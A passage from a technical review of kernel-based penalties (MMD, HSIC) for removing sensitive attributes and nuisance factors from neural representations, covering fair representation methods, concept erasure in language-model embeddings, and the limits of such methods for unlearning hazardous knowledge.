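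The rerun also weakens the idea that hiding the lighting makes a network better at recognising people. Louizos and colleagues reported 85% accuracy on identity, up from 78% for a linear classifier on the raw photographs. In the rerun, the same kind of model reached 69%, five points lower than without the MMD penalty.

HSIC did much less in a second experiment, on gene activity in 12,039 blood cells. The model split its representation into one part for biological signal and one for technical noise, and the penalty discouraged dependence between them. A linear probe on the biological part could explain 17.6% of the variation in five measures of data quality, compared with 19.5% for an existing model that had neither the penalty nor access to those measures. The paper describes this as removing "much correlation", which seems generous, although the new model's gene rankings did agree better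 with independent laboratory results.

### How a probe at chance can miss leakage

Botros and Tomczak retrained the Variational Fair Autoencoder and tested it with a linear probe. On the Adult dataset, the probe predicted gender correctly 67.4% of the time with the MMD penalty and 66.1% without it. Always guessing the larger group would be correct 67.0% of the time, so this test gives no evidence that there was any gender information for the penalty to remove.

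The penalty did narrow the gap between men and women in the average predicted probability of a high income, from 5.4 percentage points to 2.5. The model computes that prediction from the representation alone, so if the representation were independent of gender, the gap would be zero apart from sampling noise. In a harder version with gender labels on only 5% of the training examples, the gap was 8.1 points even with the penalty, and the probe again scored 67.4%.

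Accuracy can miss a dependence like this when one group is larger than the other. Suppose 67% of people are men and the representation is a single digit, which is 1 for 60% of women and 40% of men. Men with a 1 make up 0.67 × 0.4, or 27%, of the population, and women with a 1 make up 0.33 × 0.6, or 20%. So even when the digit is 1, the best prediction is "man". The best possible probe therefore predicts "man" every time and scores 67%, the same as if the digit were random. A probe could score higher only if some value of the representation were more than twice as common among women as among men.

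A two-sample test doesn't have this problem, because it compares whole groups instead of classifying individuals. In this example, a simple comparison of 200 men with 200 women would detect the difference about 98% of the time. A developer can also give the probe equal numbers from each group, which would make it right 60% of the time. But even with equal groups, pooling weak evidence from many people can reveal a difference that hardly helps to classify any one of them.

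### Training against the test itself

Deka and Sutherland built their method, MMD-B-Fair, around a two-sample test. It minimises the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a difference between the sensitive groups. To get a formula for this, they imagine splitting the data into b blocks of B points each, computing an unbiased MMD² in every block and averaging the results. An average of many independent estimates is approximately normal, so for a test with a 5% rate of false alarms:

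power ≈ Φ(√b × MMD² / √V − 1.645)

Here V is the variance of the estimate from one block, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the groups are identical, MMD² is zero and the power equals the false-alarm rate, 5%. As MMD² grows, the power approaches 100%. The blocks are needed only to derive the formula. During training, MMD² and V are estimated from ordinary batches of 64.

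The full objective also rewards the network for separating the classes it is supposed to predict:

total loss = λₛ × power for the sensitive groups − λₜ × power for the target classes + λ_c × classification loss

Power has an advantage over MMD here because it can't exceed 1. Once the target classes are easy to tell apart, separating them further barely lowers the loss, and further progress can come from making the sensitive groups harder to distinguish. With an unbounded measure, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing the target classes apart while the sensitive groups stayed distinguishable. Shrinking the representation also does little to lower the loss, because MMD² is divided by √V and the two shrink together. When Deka and Sutherland replaced the power term for the sensitive groups with a normalised MMD, the penalty overwhelmed the classifier. The representations became perfectly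 fair, but predictions of the target were no better than random.

Deka and Sutherland compute the sensitive power over their grid of bandwidths, which is simpler than training a second network to keep searching for a better kernel. They tested MMD-B-Fair on Adult, on a version of Health with a different target, and on COMPAS, which contains the criminal records of more than 5,000 people in Florida. Small neural networks, used as probes, predicted the sensitive group from its representations only as accurately as always guessing the larger group, which gives 50% on Adult, 66% on COMPAS and 76% on Health. Another method, sIPM, did equally well at a slightly higher penalty strength. LAFTR trains an adversary to predict the sensitive group, and FCRL limits an estimate of the information that the representation carries about it. Probes identified the sensitive group 100% of the time with both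 of these methods, even at strong settings.

Deka and Sutherland also checked their method with an MMD test whose kernel they trained to tell the groups apart. They conclude that such tests are "far more sensitive measures of attribute leakage than classification accuracy". In another experiment, they used the Health representations to predict five groups of medical conditions that had played no part in training. For one of these, the basic version of MMD-B-Fair gave positive predictions to the two age groups at rates 34 percentage points apart. If the penalty was as strong here as in the probe experiment, the probes had missed a large dependence. That is quite possible because the larger group makes up 76% of the data. A probe can do better than always guessing that group only if some representation is more than three times as common in the smaller group as in the larger one.

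FCRL had the opposite mismatch. Positive prediction rates from its representations differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between age groups, but probes could still identify the age group every time. Outputs that look fair therefore don't show that the attribute has been removed from the representations.

### When the label gives the factor away

Some leakage is unavoidable when the label is correlated with the nuisance factor. Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women in the data have high incomes. If a representation predicts income perfectly, a probe can work out the income and guess "man" when it's high and "woman" when it's low. That probe is right about gender 80% of the time, whatever kernel the penalty uses and however large λ is.

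To remove this leakage, the network has to make mistakes. If the representation is independent of gender, any prediction made from it labels the same fraction r of men and women as having high incomes. Since 80% of men and 20% of women actually do, the error rate is at least |r − 0.8| for men and |r − 0.2| for women. These add up to at least 0.6 whatever r is, so with equal numbers of men and women, accuracy on income can't exceed 70%.

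Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, state the general rule that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in how common the label is. They measured the loss in performance on five data sets of personal records and two chest X-ray tasks, using a method that models each group's distribution explicitly. Their scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. On a data set called Dutch, they removed half the positive examples from the group that had fewer. Making the representation independent of the sensitive attribute then lowered the best probe's score from 0.77 to 0.52, but it also lowered the task score from 0.90 to 0.71.

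The usual response is to condition the penalty on the label. The penalty then compares men and women with high incomes, does the same for those with low incomes, and adds the results, rather than comparing all men with all women. A representation that predicts income perfectly can now have zero penalty, because it may be the same for everyone within each income class. MMD-B-Fair has a version that does this. In Parikh and colleagues' experiment on the Dutch dataset, conditioning kept the task score at 0.89 and lowered the score of probes working within a single class from 0.77 to 0.56.

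Conditioning does not make the representation independent of the attribute overall. A probe that could compare people across classes still scored 0.68 on Dutch, and in the income example, conditioning would leave the probe at 80%. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants a fair classifier, since conditioning gives the groups equal error rates, but it doesn't help one who wants nobody to be able to read the attribute from the representation.

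Conditioning has other drawbacks. It needs examples labelled for both the target and the sensitive attribute, whereas the basic version of MMD-B-Fair can use a separate collection for each label. It also divides the data into smaller groups, and Parikh and colleagues found that it failed to equalise error rates on a crime data set where one group had fewer than 80 rows. Finally, conditioning can erase real differences within a class. If patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of a disease, matching the groups gives the same representation to patients whose illness differs in severity.

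In return, conditioning on the label is more stable. If the label becomes more common in one group but each class otherwise looks the same, representations matched within classes still match, while those matched only overall generally don't, because their match depended on the old mix of classes. When Parikh and colleagues changed the mix this way, the gap in positive predictions for the unconditioned method grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

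A researcher can also keep the same penalty and change the probe to measure only leakage that doesn't come through the label. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this with tweets. In some of their training sets, one demographic group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They trained and tested their probes on balanced data, where knowing the sentiment doesn't help to guess the group. Without any removal, a probe identified the writer's race 73.5% of the time when the network had been trained on unbalanced tweets, and 64.5% when it had been trained on balanced ones. Since the probe couldn't use the label in either case, the correlation had apparently led the network to encode more about race itself.

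### Recovery after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg mainly studied adversarial training, the best-known alternative to a kernel penalty. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the representation, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. Even when the adversary does no better than guessing, the representation may still contain the attribute.

In their experiment with balanced tweets, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, which reached 56.0%. Its accuracy rose to 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In a different task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier predicted race with 63.1% accuracy, compared with 71.5% when there was no adversary. The adversarial training had therefore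 removed some of the information about race, but far from all of it.

The adversary had the same capacity as the new classifier, so it wasn't too simple to find the information. The new classifier did better because the encoder had trained against that particular adversary throughout, and stopped changing before the new classifier began training. Larger adversaries didn't help remove information about race in the sentiment task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

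An MMD penalty avoids this failure because it has no trained adversary that could fall behind. For a given kernel and batch, the formula directly gives the score of the best smooth probe. However, the kernel fixes in advance which probes count as smooth, whereas an adversary can in principle learn to find any pattern.

Stronger adversaries haven't solved the problem since. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding their sex, the tissue, the laboratory platform and the source study. They updated the adversary five times in each training step to strengthen it. Its loss rose and levelled off, as expected when the encoder hides the attributes successfully, but a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable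 information about them. It usually recovered less as the adversarial penalty grew, though not steadily. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too limited, or that some of the attributes were correlated with age, which would make some leakage unavoidable.

Later classifiers can also recover sensitive information from representations trained without an adversary. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) searched supposedly fair representations for sensitive information using automated machine learning, which tries many kinds of classifier and keeps the best. After 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 automated ones, they concluded that deterministic methods that don't round their outputs have serious trouble removing it. Parikh and colleagues compared several methods on chest X-rays, including an MMD penalty, and tested the results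 with five fresh probes. Every method lowered the probes' scores, but none achieved exact independence. Even with the best method overall, the score for predicting a patient's sex fell only from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64.

Deterministic networks have this difficulty because they can give every photograph a different representation. Each representation then corresponds to one photograph and its lighting, so someone with unlimited data could always work out the lighting from the representation, however thoroughly the groups seemed to overlap. For true independence, the encoder has to give the same representation to photographs taken in different light. Rounding does this by merging nearby representations. Random noise, as in the Variational Fair Autoencoder, does something similar by making the ranges of representations for different photographs overlap.

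## Kernel-based erasure of concepts from language-model embeddings

A developer who can't retrain a language model can still edit its embeddings, the vectors it computes for whole texts, before passing them to other software. Concept-erasure methods learn a function that changes each embedding so that, ideally, no probe can read a chosen concept from it, such as the gender of the person described. Several of these methods enforce a condition weaker than independence, so they defeat fewer probes and premise 2 doesn't cover them.

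### Guardedness

Embeddings are guarded against a class of probes if no probe in that class predicts the concept better than a guess based only on how common each value of the concept is. If the class includes every possible probe, and predictions can be probabilities, embeddings are guarded exactly when they are independent of the concept.

LEACE guards against linear probes by making the groups' averages equal. How much of a concept it leaves behind depends on the concept. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied it to the middle layers of 13 language models to erase gender, the safety of a chatbot's answer, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). LEACE hid sycophancy from a small neural network, but averaged over all three concepts, the network still did about 18 percentage points better than chance.

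KCE and kSAL try to stop nonlinear probes by doing linear erasure in a kernel's feature space. They map each embedding to its kernel features, then remove the directions a linear probe could use to detect the concept.

The two lighting groups used to introduce MMD, one with the values −1 and 1 and the other with only 0, show why this isn't enough. Suppose the features are x and x². Their averages are (0, 1) in the first group and (0, 0) in the second, so the method deletes x², the only feature whose average differs. A linear probe can't use the remaining feature, x, because it averages 0 in both groups, but any probe that squares x can tell the groups apart perfectly. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, but the averages of two groups still differ along only one direction, and deleting that direction leaves all the others.

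Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that KCE and kSAL guard against linear probes in one particular feature space, which would guarantee independence only if the features were roughly Gaussian.

The alternative is to minimise the HSIC between the concept and the edited output, which applies the kernel after the edit instead of before it. In the example, the output x is distributed differently in the two groups, so its HSIC with the concept is above zero under a Gaussian kernel, and x needs further editing. However, no formula gives the best edit, so the developer has to search for it by training.

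### How Obliviator works

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, carries out this search in rounds. Each round has two steps. In the first, it trains a small neural network, the encoder, to minimise:

loss = HSIC(z, s) − τ₁ HSIC(z, x) − τ₂ HSIC(z, xᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(z, y)

Here z is the encoder's output, s is the unwanted concept, x is the original embedding, xᵢ is the input to round i, and y is the label for a task the embeddings should still support, such as predicting the person's profession. The first term removes the concept. The others reward the encoder for keeping information, with weights τ that the developer chooses. Without task labels, the last term drops out, and the encoder has to preserve task information indirectly by keeping z dependent on x and xᵢ.

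The terms in x and xᵢ are useful even with task labels. HSIC sums many separate components of dependence, and an optimiser given only the total may discard the weak ones. A component that is very weak in the dependence on y may be stronger in the dependence on x.

The second step rearranges the encoder's output so that the useful information is easier for the next round to find:

1. Compute a list of kernel features for every output z.
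2. Keep only the combinations of features that have zero covariance with the concept.
3. Among these, find the combinations that covary most with x, xᵢ and, if available, y. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly and whose solutions come ranked by strength.
4. Discard the weak combinations. The values of the remaining ones become the input to the next round.

Items 1 and 2 amount to linear erasure in a feature space and have the weakness just described, so the next round trains a new encoder and again measures HSIC on its output.

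Obliviator approximates the Gaussian kernel's feature list with 1,500 to 6,000 random waves. This lets it compute HSIC on a whole data set at once, which avoids much of the noise of small batches. It also normalises the vectors so that the encoder can't change HSIC just by rescaling its output.

The rounds matter, because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with the same loss, the accuracy of the gender probes fell, levelled off and began to oscillate without reaching chance. Using a deeper encoder did not improve the result.

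### How close Obliviator came to chance

The main test used short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time. Two other data sets consist of tweets, with race as the concept to erase. The task is to predict the tweet's sentiment in one data set and whether it mentions another user in the other. The race labels record dialect, either African-American or Standard American English. Always guessing the more common dialect is right 63% of the time in the sentiment data and 50% in the mention data.

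The embeddings came from BERT and GPT-2, two older and smaller language models, and from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each result, Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines (classifiers built on a kernel, here a Gaussian one) as probes, and reported the most accurate of the ten.

The Obliviator paper compares its method with several rivals on BERT. With BERT fine-tuned on the task and Obliviator given task labels, the best rival stayed 12 points above chance on mentions, 13 on sentiment and 14 on biographies. With frozen BERT and no task labels, the best rival's gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator got close to chance in all six cases.

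They ran the rounds until these same probes were near chance, so the same probes were used both to decide when to stop and to measure the result. Two further checks make the result more convincing. Random forests and a network with five hidden layers found less leakage than the original ten probes. As erasure proceeded, the five-layer network's accuracy also fell to near chance on the embeddings it was trained on. A flexible network can usually memorise its training data, so this failure suggests that the two groups' embeddings had become thoroughly mixed.

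The last few points of leakage took the longest to remove. With frozen BERT and no task labels, lowering the gender probe's accuracy on the biographies from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds. Lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, about two thirds of the total.

### What erasure cost

On the tweets, Obliviator hid race with little loss of task accuracy when it could use task labels, and a larger loss when it could not. On the biographies, task accuracy fell more, by an amount that depended on the model. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared Obliviator with their own method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. When Obliviator reduced gender accuracy on BERT embeddings to about 56%, profession accuracy fell from about 80% to 56% without task labels and to 61% with them.

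Akbari and colleagues found a better trade-off on Llama and, with task labels, a much better one on DeepSeek, where they describe the final loss as mild. They take this to suggest that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between the concept and the task. In the later comparison on DeepSeek, Simai and colleagues give Obliviator a profession accuracy of roughly 50% to 70% at low leakage, compared with 85% for the unedited embeddings. Even the smallest loss in that range, about 15 points, is hard to call mild.

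Erasure also reduces task accuracy more when the task and the concept are correlated. In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues used tweet embeddings from an older model, DeepMoji, and erased race until probes identified it 55% of the time. When race and sentiment were unrelated, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They blame a biased estimate of HSIC, but with such a correlation some loss is unavoidable even if the estimate is perfect.

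### Probes that fail because training is hard

In an unsuccessful version of Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with four hidden layers. Neural-network probes identified gender from its embeddings no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel was about 80% accurate on the same embeddings. After they applied the eigenvalue step to reduce the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. That step only computes new vectors from the old ones, so it can't have added information about gender. The networks had failed at first because the information, though present in the embeddings, was hard to learn from.

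The striped circle was a constructed example of a pattern that one method finds and another misses. Here, training an encoder with an HSIC penalty produced such a pattern, and a standard neural network missed it completely.

Simai and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They edited its internal states with MiMiC, a method that matches the means and covariances of the states for toxic and non-toxic text. Newly trained probes then classified toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8%. When they applied the inverse of the edit, which anyone who knows the edit can calculate, accuracy rose to 84.9%. A reversible transformation can't create information, so the edited states contained more information about toxicity than the first probes detected.

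### Reconstruction plus an HSIC penalty

The method of Simai and colleagues keeps HSIC for erasure but not for preservation. An encoder turns the embedding x into a shorter code z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the concept c:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

As in the Variational Fair Autoencoder, the decoder receives the concept separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Neither part of the loss uses task labels.

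They prove that a code meeting two conditions is as good as an erased code can be. The conditions are that the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and that z is independent of c. The proof uses entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a quantity is, and mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because z is computed from x and is independent of c:

I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c)

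The first term on the right is the uncertainty about x that remains once the concept c is known, and the encoder does not affect it. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the code z is also known. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so z then carries as much information about x as any code independent of c could.

The theorem contributes a result about preservation. It assumes independence and doesn't show that training achieves it, so it provides no new information about whether a low penalty means the concept is gone. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on finite samples isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions.

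If we also assume that x is made from two independent ingredients, the concept and everything else worth keeping, then z preserves the second in full. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealized, and the biographies violate it because profession and gender are correlated.

Perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the code alone is still useful for a task. For example, a code could record each person's height relative to others of the same sex. It would be independent of sex, and a decoder given the sex could recover the exact height, so both conditions of the theorem would hold. But someone with only the code couldn't tell a person's actual height.

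In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between the concept and one of three useful quantities. Leakage of the concept stayed at chance throughout. The correlated quantity became steadily harder to recover, but the other two remained almost intact.

### Why HSIC is better for erasing than for preserving

With a characteristic kernel, HSIC and mutual information agree at zero, so HSIC has the right target for erasure.

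When HSIC and mutual information are above zero, they don't always rise and fall together. Scaling down a code z lowers its HSIC with x if the bandwidth is fixed, but leaves their mutual information unchanged. Simai and colleagues use this to show that two codes can have the same HSIC with x while containing different amounts of information about x. Maximising HSIC, as Obliviator does to preserve information, can therefore favour a code that suits the kernel over one that retains more information. Obliviator's normalisation prevents simple rescaling but doesn't solve the problem in general.

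The same disagreement affects erasure whenever the penalty stays above zero, as it does in practice. Simai and colleagues give every code the same length before computing HSIC, so the encoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking the codes. A small drawback is that the penalty can't detect a concept encoded in the length of z, which only tests on the finished code can rule out.

### Results for the newer method

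The next table compares the two methods on the biographies at roughly matched gender leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without task labels.

| Embeddings from | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, reconstruction plus HSIC | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
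| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

If these figures are right, most of what Obliviator lost on BERT was avoidable. The Llama comparison is less informative about full erasure, because a gender accuracy of 63% is nine points above chance. Simai and colleagues also report the best of five training runs for each method, which makes every method look better than it would in a typical run.

They checked their own codes with three more kinds of probe. The best of these beat chance by 3 points on the biographies and by 1 point on the sentiment tweets. On the mention tweets, a neural network beat chance by 3 points, but the simplest probe, a nearest-neighbour classifier that looks up the most similar training examples, beat chance by 7, the largest margin of all.

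They also ran the held-out permutation test for HSIC on both sets of tweets, using 20 separate samples of each size and a 5% significance level. At that level, independent codes would fail about one test in 20 by chance.

| Tweets per sample | Unedited BERT, either set | Erased codes, mention | Erased codes, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 fail | 0 of 20 fail | 0 of 20 fail |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 fail | 4 of 20 fail | 4 of 20 fail |
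| 5,000 | 20 of 20 fail | 13 of 20 fail | 10 of 20 fail |

The codes still depend on race, but so weakly that detecting the dependence takes thousands of tweets. HSIC on held-out data fell by a factor of at least 84 for mentions and 67 for sentiment. On the sentiment tweets, where one group makes up 63% of the data, all the extra probes scored within about a point of chance, but half the tests with 5,000 tweets detected a dependence.

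Simai and colleagues measured Obliviator's fairness, running time, and task accuracy at matched leakage, but they didn't run the permutation test on it. Their evidence that Obliviator preserves less is fairly strong, but it doesn't settle which method comes closer to independence.

### Erasure without HSIC

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses an MMD penalty and restricts the edit to an orthogonal projection, which deletes some directions of the embedding and leaves the rest unchanged. In this approach, which the paper calls density matching, the developer chooses how many directions to keep, and training searches for those in which the groups' distributions match best.

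The penalty sums Gaussian kernels of five bandwidths but still left information that linear probes could use. A difference in averages that is small compared with the bandwidth barely raises the MMD, but a linear probe can exploit it if the embeddings vary little in that direction. Applying LEACE first fixed most of the problem. On BERT embeddings of biographies, the combined method lowered gender accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9% with 150 directions kept, and to 54.1% with 50. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5% and 54.1% respectively. On tweets, race accuracy was still 57.2%, down from 88.0%, with only 15 directions kept.

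One of the rivals in these comparisons is KRaM, introduced in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023). It is designed to push embeddings with the same concept value away from one another while keeping the overall spread roughly constant. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard neural-network probe and found KRaM about 3 points above chance on gender. The Obliviator experiments counted the best of ten probes, and every rival, including KRaM, was at least 8 points above chance on the same kind of BERT embeddings. The stronger probes are a likely reason for the difference, though the two groups' implementations may also differ.

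MANCE, a method by Avitan and colleagues, trains a neural-network probe, moves each embedding in a direction that makes the probe less certain, and trains a new probe every eight rounds. It allows only movements that resemble the natural variation among nearby embeddings, a restriction meant to protect other information. The best version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE, then removes two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

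Across the 13 language models and three concepts, MANCE++ left an average leakage of 1.6 points when other abilities could lose at most one point of accuracy, and 0.0 when they could lose five. Obliviator left 4.3 and 4.0 points under the same limits. The comparison between the two methods is uncertain because they were not averaged over the same cases. The MANCE++ averages omit a few cases in which it exceeded the limit. One table for Obliviator includes all 39 cases, but in another, which includes only 13 to 19, its leakage is zero.

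The MANCE++ figures probably also understate leakage. Avitan and colleagues chose the round with the least leakage on the same test data they used for their reported results, and they measured leakage with a single small neural network, the kind of probe that MANCE trains against. Given the single-encoder result, finding zero leakage with one such network is weak evidence of independence.

### Putting an edited vector back into the model

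Obliviator's eigenvalue step determines how many dimensions its output has. As Avitan and colleagues note, the output may therefore not fit back into the model, whose later layers require vectors of a fixed length. MANCE and density matching don't have this problem.

A decoder can restore the right length, but small errors build up when the model generates text. Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen's final internal state with a decoded version at every word. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the original model predicts a text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807, so the output was unusable. Encoding and decoding without changing the concept did similar damage. Simai and colleagues got fluent text when they instead added only the difference between two decoded versions to the original state. But this keeps whatever the decoder failed to reconstruct, which may include traces of the concept.

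None of these methods changes the model's weights, so even a perfect edit would affect only the vectors that pass through it. Anyone with the model can run a biography through BERT again and get the original embedding, from which a probe identifies the person's gender 99% of the time.

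## Why removing a nuisance factor differs from removing hazardous knowledge

Premise 3 is that a model no longer stores information that no probe can read. The word "stores" fits a nuisance factor poorly, because the direction of the light is in the photograph and a face recogniser's weights contain at most a way of extracting it. A factual question doesn't contain its own answer, so a language model has to supply the answer from its weights.

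*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance as anything that affects the input but carries no information about the task. Lighting fits this definition when the task is to identify people, but the answer to a hazardous question does not, because producing that answer is the task.

### What the two penalties would have to measure

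A nuisance penalty compares representations with labels, averaging over many inputs while the weights stay fixed. Deeb and Roger define removal from the weights by averaging over the possible answers instead. In their example of the World Health Organization, a method has removed the founding year if the final weights don't differ predictably between a world where it is 1948 and one where it is 1949:

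I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning method, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information. No training penalty can compute this quantity, because the developer has only one world and one trained model. In that world the answer to a given question never changes, so HSIC computed on that question alone would be zero even before unlearning. A penalty has to pool many questions with different answers and measure whether the representations vary with the answers, much as PINT does with the tokens that follow each point in a text.

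The choice of label matters too. If a developer labels texts as hazardous or harmless and penalises dependence on that label, the penalty targets recognition of the topic rather than knowledge of its facts. Many people can recognise a page of Hungarian without being able to read it. A representation can also contain knowledge without identifying the topic. Suppose it contains only the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and the four letters are equally common in virology and history. The representation is independent of the topic, yet it contains the right answer to every virology question.

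A model that had never seen virology could probably still tell a virology paper from a recipe, so zero is the wrong target for topic recognition. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) allows for this, as Yong and colleagues do, by using retrained image classifiers as the standard. It estimates how much information each layer carries about whether a photograph belongs to the forgotten class. Some methods removed more of this information than retraining would have, which Jeon, Jeung and colleagues call over-unlearning.

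### Data, side effects and attackers

A nuisance penalty needs a label for each training input. Nobody can label everything hazardous in a language model's training data, so developers work from samples. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the forget and retain sets therefore differ from those used in unlearning for privacy. In the privacy setting, the two sets together make up the training data, and the aim is a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set alone. In unlearning a capability, both are curated collections of examples, which may never have been in the training data.

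The two tasks also differ in what the model must keep. A face recogniser only has to keep recognising faces, and the developer has labels for measuring how well it does so. A general language model has to keep all its other abilities, including knowledge of ordinary biology that is close to the hazardous kind. It may also be able to infer the removed knowledge from what it keeps. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives an example from copyright, explaining that an image generator retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spider-Man could still produce something very like him, because it generalises from the remaining pictures.

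When the concept is a nuisance factor, there may be no attacker trying to recover it. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026), the penalty acts only on the detector's final score, to stop the detector from relying on cues that work differently across demographic groups. The detector did best on several fairness measures, although a linear probe recovered less information about the group from other detectors' representations. That is a good result if the aim is fair decisions. Parikh and colleagues argue against trying to remove all demographic information in such cases, and recommend keeping the smallest amount that still allows accurate, robust and fair predictions.

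An attacker does matter when they can see the representation but not the input. Someone who has the photograph can see the lighting directly. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, consider a phone that runs the first layers of a network and sends the result to a server. Independence is the right protection there because the server sees only that result. By contrast, a person seeking hazardous knowledge from a model with public weights can choose the questions, inspect every layer and fine-tune the model.

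### What later layers can't recover

The best argument for penalising a hidden layer is the data-processing inequality. Suppose s is the concept, x the input, z₁ the penalised layer's whole output and z₂ a later layer, and each is computed only from the one before:

s → x → z₁ → z₂, so I(s; z₂) ≤ I(s; z₁)

Later layers, like probes, can use only what z₁ contains, which is also the reason behind premise 2. If z₁ is independent of s, then all later layers and the network's answer are also independent of s.

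The inequality counts all information, however hard it is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantity that counts only the information a chosen class of predictors can use, and this quantity can grow from one layer to the next. In the paper's example, decrypting a message adds no information but makes its contents far easier to use.

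Song and Shmatikov found such an effect in a network trained to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. They used adversarial training to hide the exact type of scene, and a fresh classifier then identified the type only 12.6% of the time. They then trained a small network to convert the first network's representations into ones like an ordinary network's, and a classifier trained on the converted versions was right 19.7% of the time. Like Obliviator's eigenvalue step, the conversion only made existing information easier to use. This can happen whenever the penalty is merely small, but not if independence is exact.

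### Routes around a penalised layer

The inequality applies only if z₁ includes everything that the later layers receive. A language model has a separate vector at every token position, and attention lets later layers combine them. Suppose one position holds the result of a coin flip, and another holds the same result when s is 0 and the opposite result when s is 1. Neither vector alone reveals anything about s, so a penalty computed separately at each position would be zero, but comparing the two vectors gives s exactly.

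*Amnesic Probing* (2020) shows how a partial edit can fail in the language model BERT. The experiment removed linear information about a word's part of speech from the word vectors at one layer, but left BERT's special marker tokens unedited. After an edit at one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Information may have passed through the unedited tokens or survived in nonlinear form in the edited vectors, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

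Many networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output before passing the sum on, so a concept can also bypass a penalty that applies only to the block's output. Achille and Soatto note that in such networks the chain in the inequality may fail between individual layers but still holds between whole blocks. A developer should therefore apply the penalty to the sum.

Layers before the penalised one can also keep the concept. In an extreme example, Jeon and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image classifier so that it stopped naming one class. The earlier layers were unchanged, yet the classifier came closer to a properly retrained network than any of five established unlearning methods did on a common test of whether a network's outputs reveal its training data.

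Finally, the concept may appear on inputs that the penalty never covered. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. On such a training set, HSIC between the representation and race is zero, because the race label never varies. But when they gave these networks faces of four races, new classifiers identified race from the representations 61% to 62% of the time. The rate was 62% for networks trained on all the races, and guessing would have been right 43% of the time.

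### Two toy models

Even if a penalty closed all these routes, the weights could still matter. Two small models show how differently weights can behave after a penalty reaches zero.

In the nuisance model, the input contains a useful quantity u and a nuisance s, which are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The representation is a single number:

z = w_u u + w_s s

After training with the penalty, w_u = 1 and w_s = 0, so z is fully independent of s. Someone now switches the penalty off and trains z to predict s, minimising half the mean squared error:

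½E[(z − s)²] = ½[w_u² + (w_s − 1)²]

With a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step moves w_s a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 and w_u a tenth of the remaining distance to 0. After ten steps:

- w_s = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65
- w_u = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35
- correlation between z and s = 0.65 / √(0.65² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.88

Even after complete removal, the model quickly relearns the nuisance factor s because the input still contains it. The weights kept nothing about s, so a model that started with the same weights but had never used s would learn it at exactly the same speed.

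The knowledge model stores the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, fifty of each, coded as +1 and −1. Its representation of question q is:

z = g × v_q

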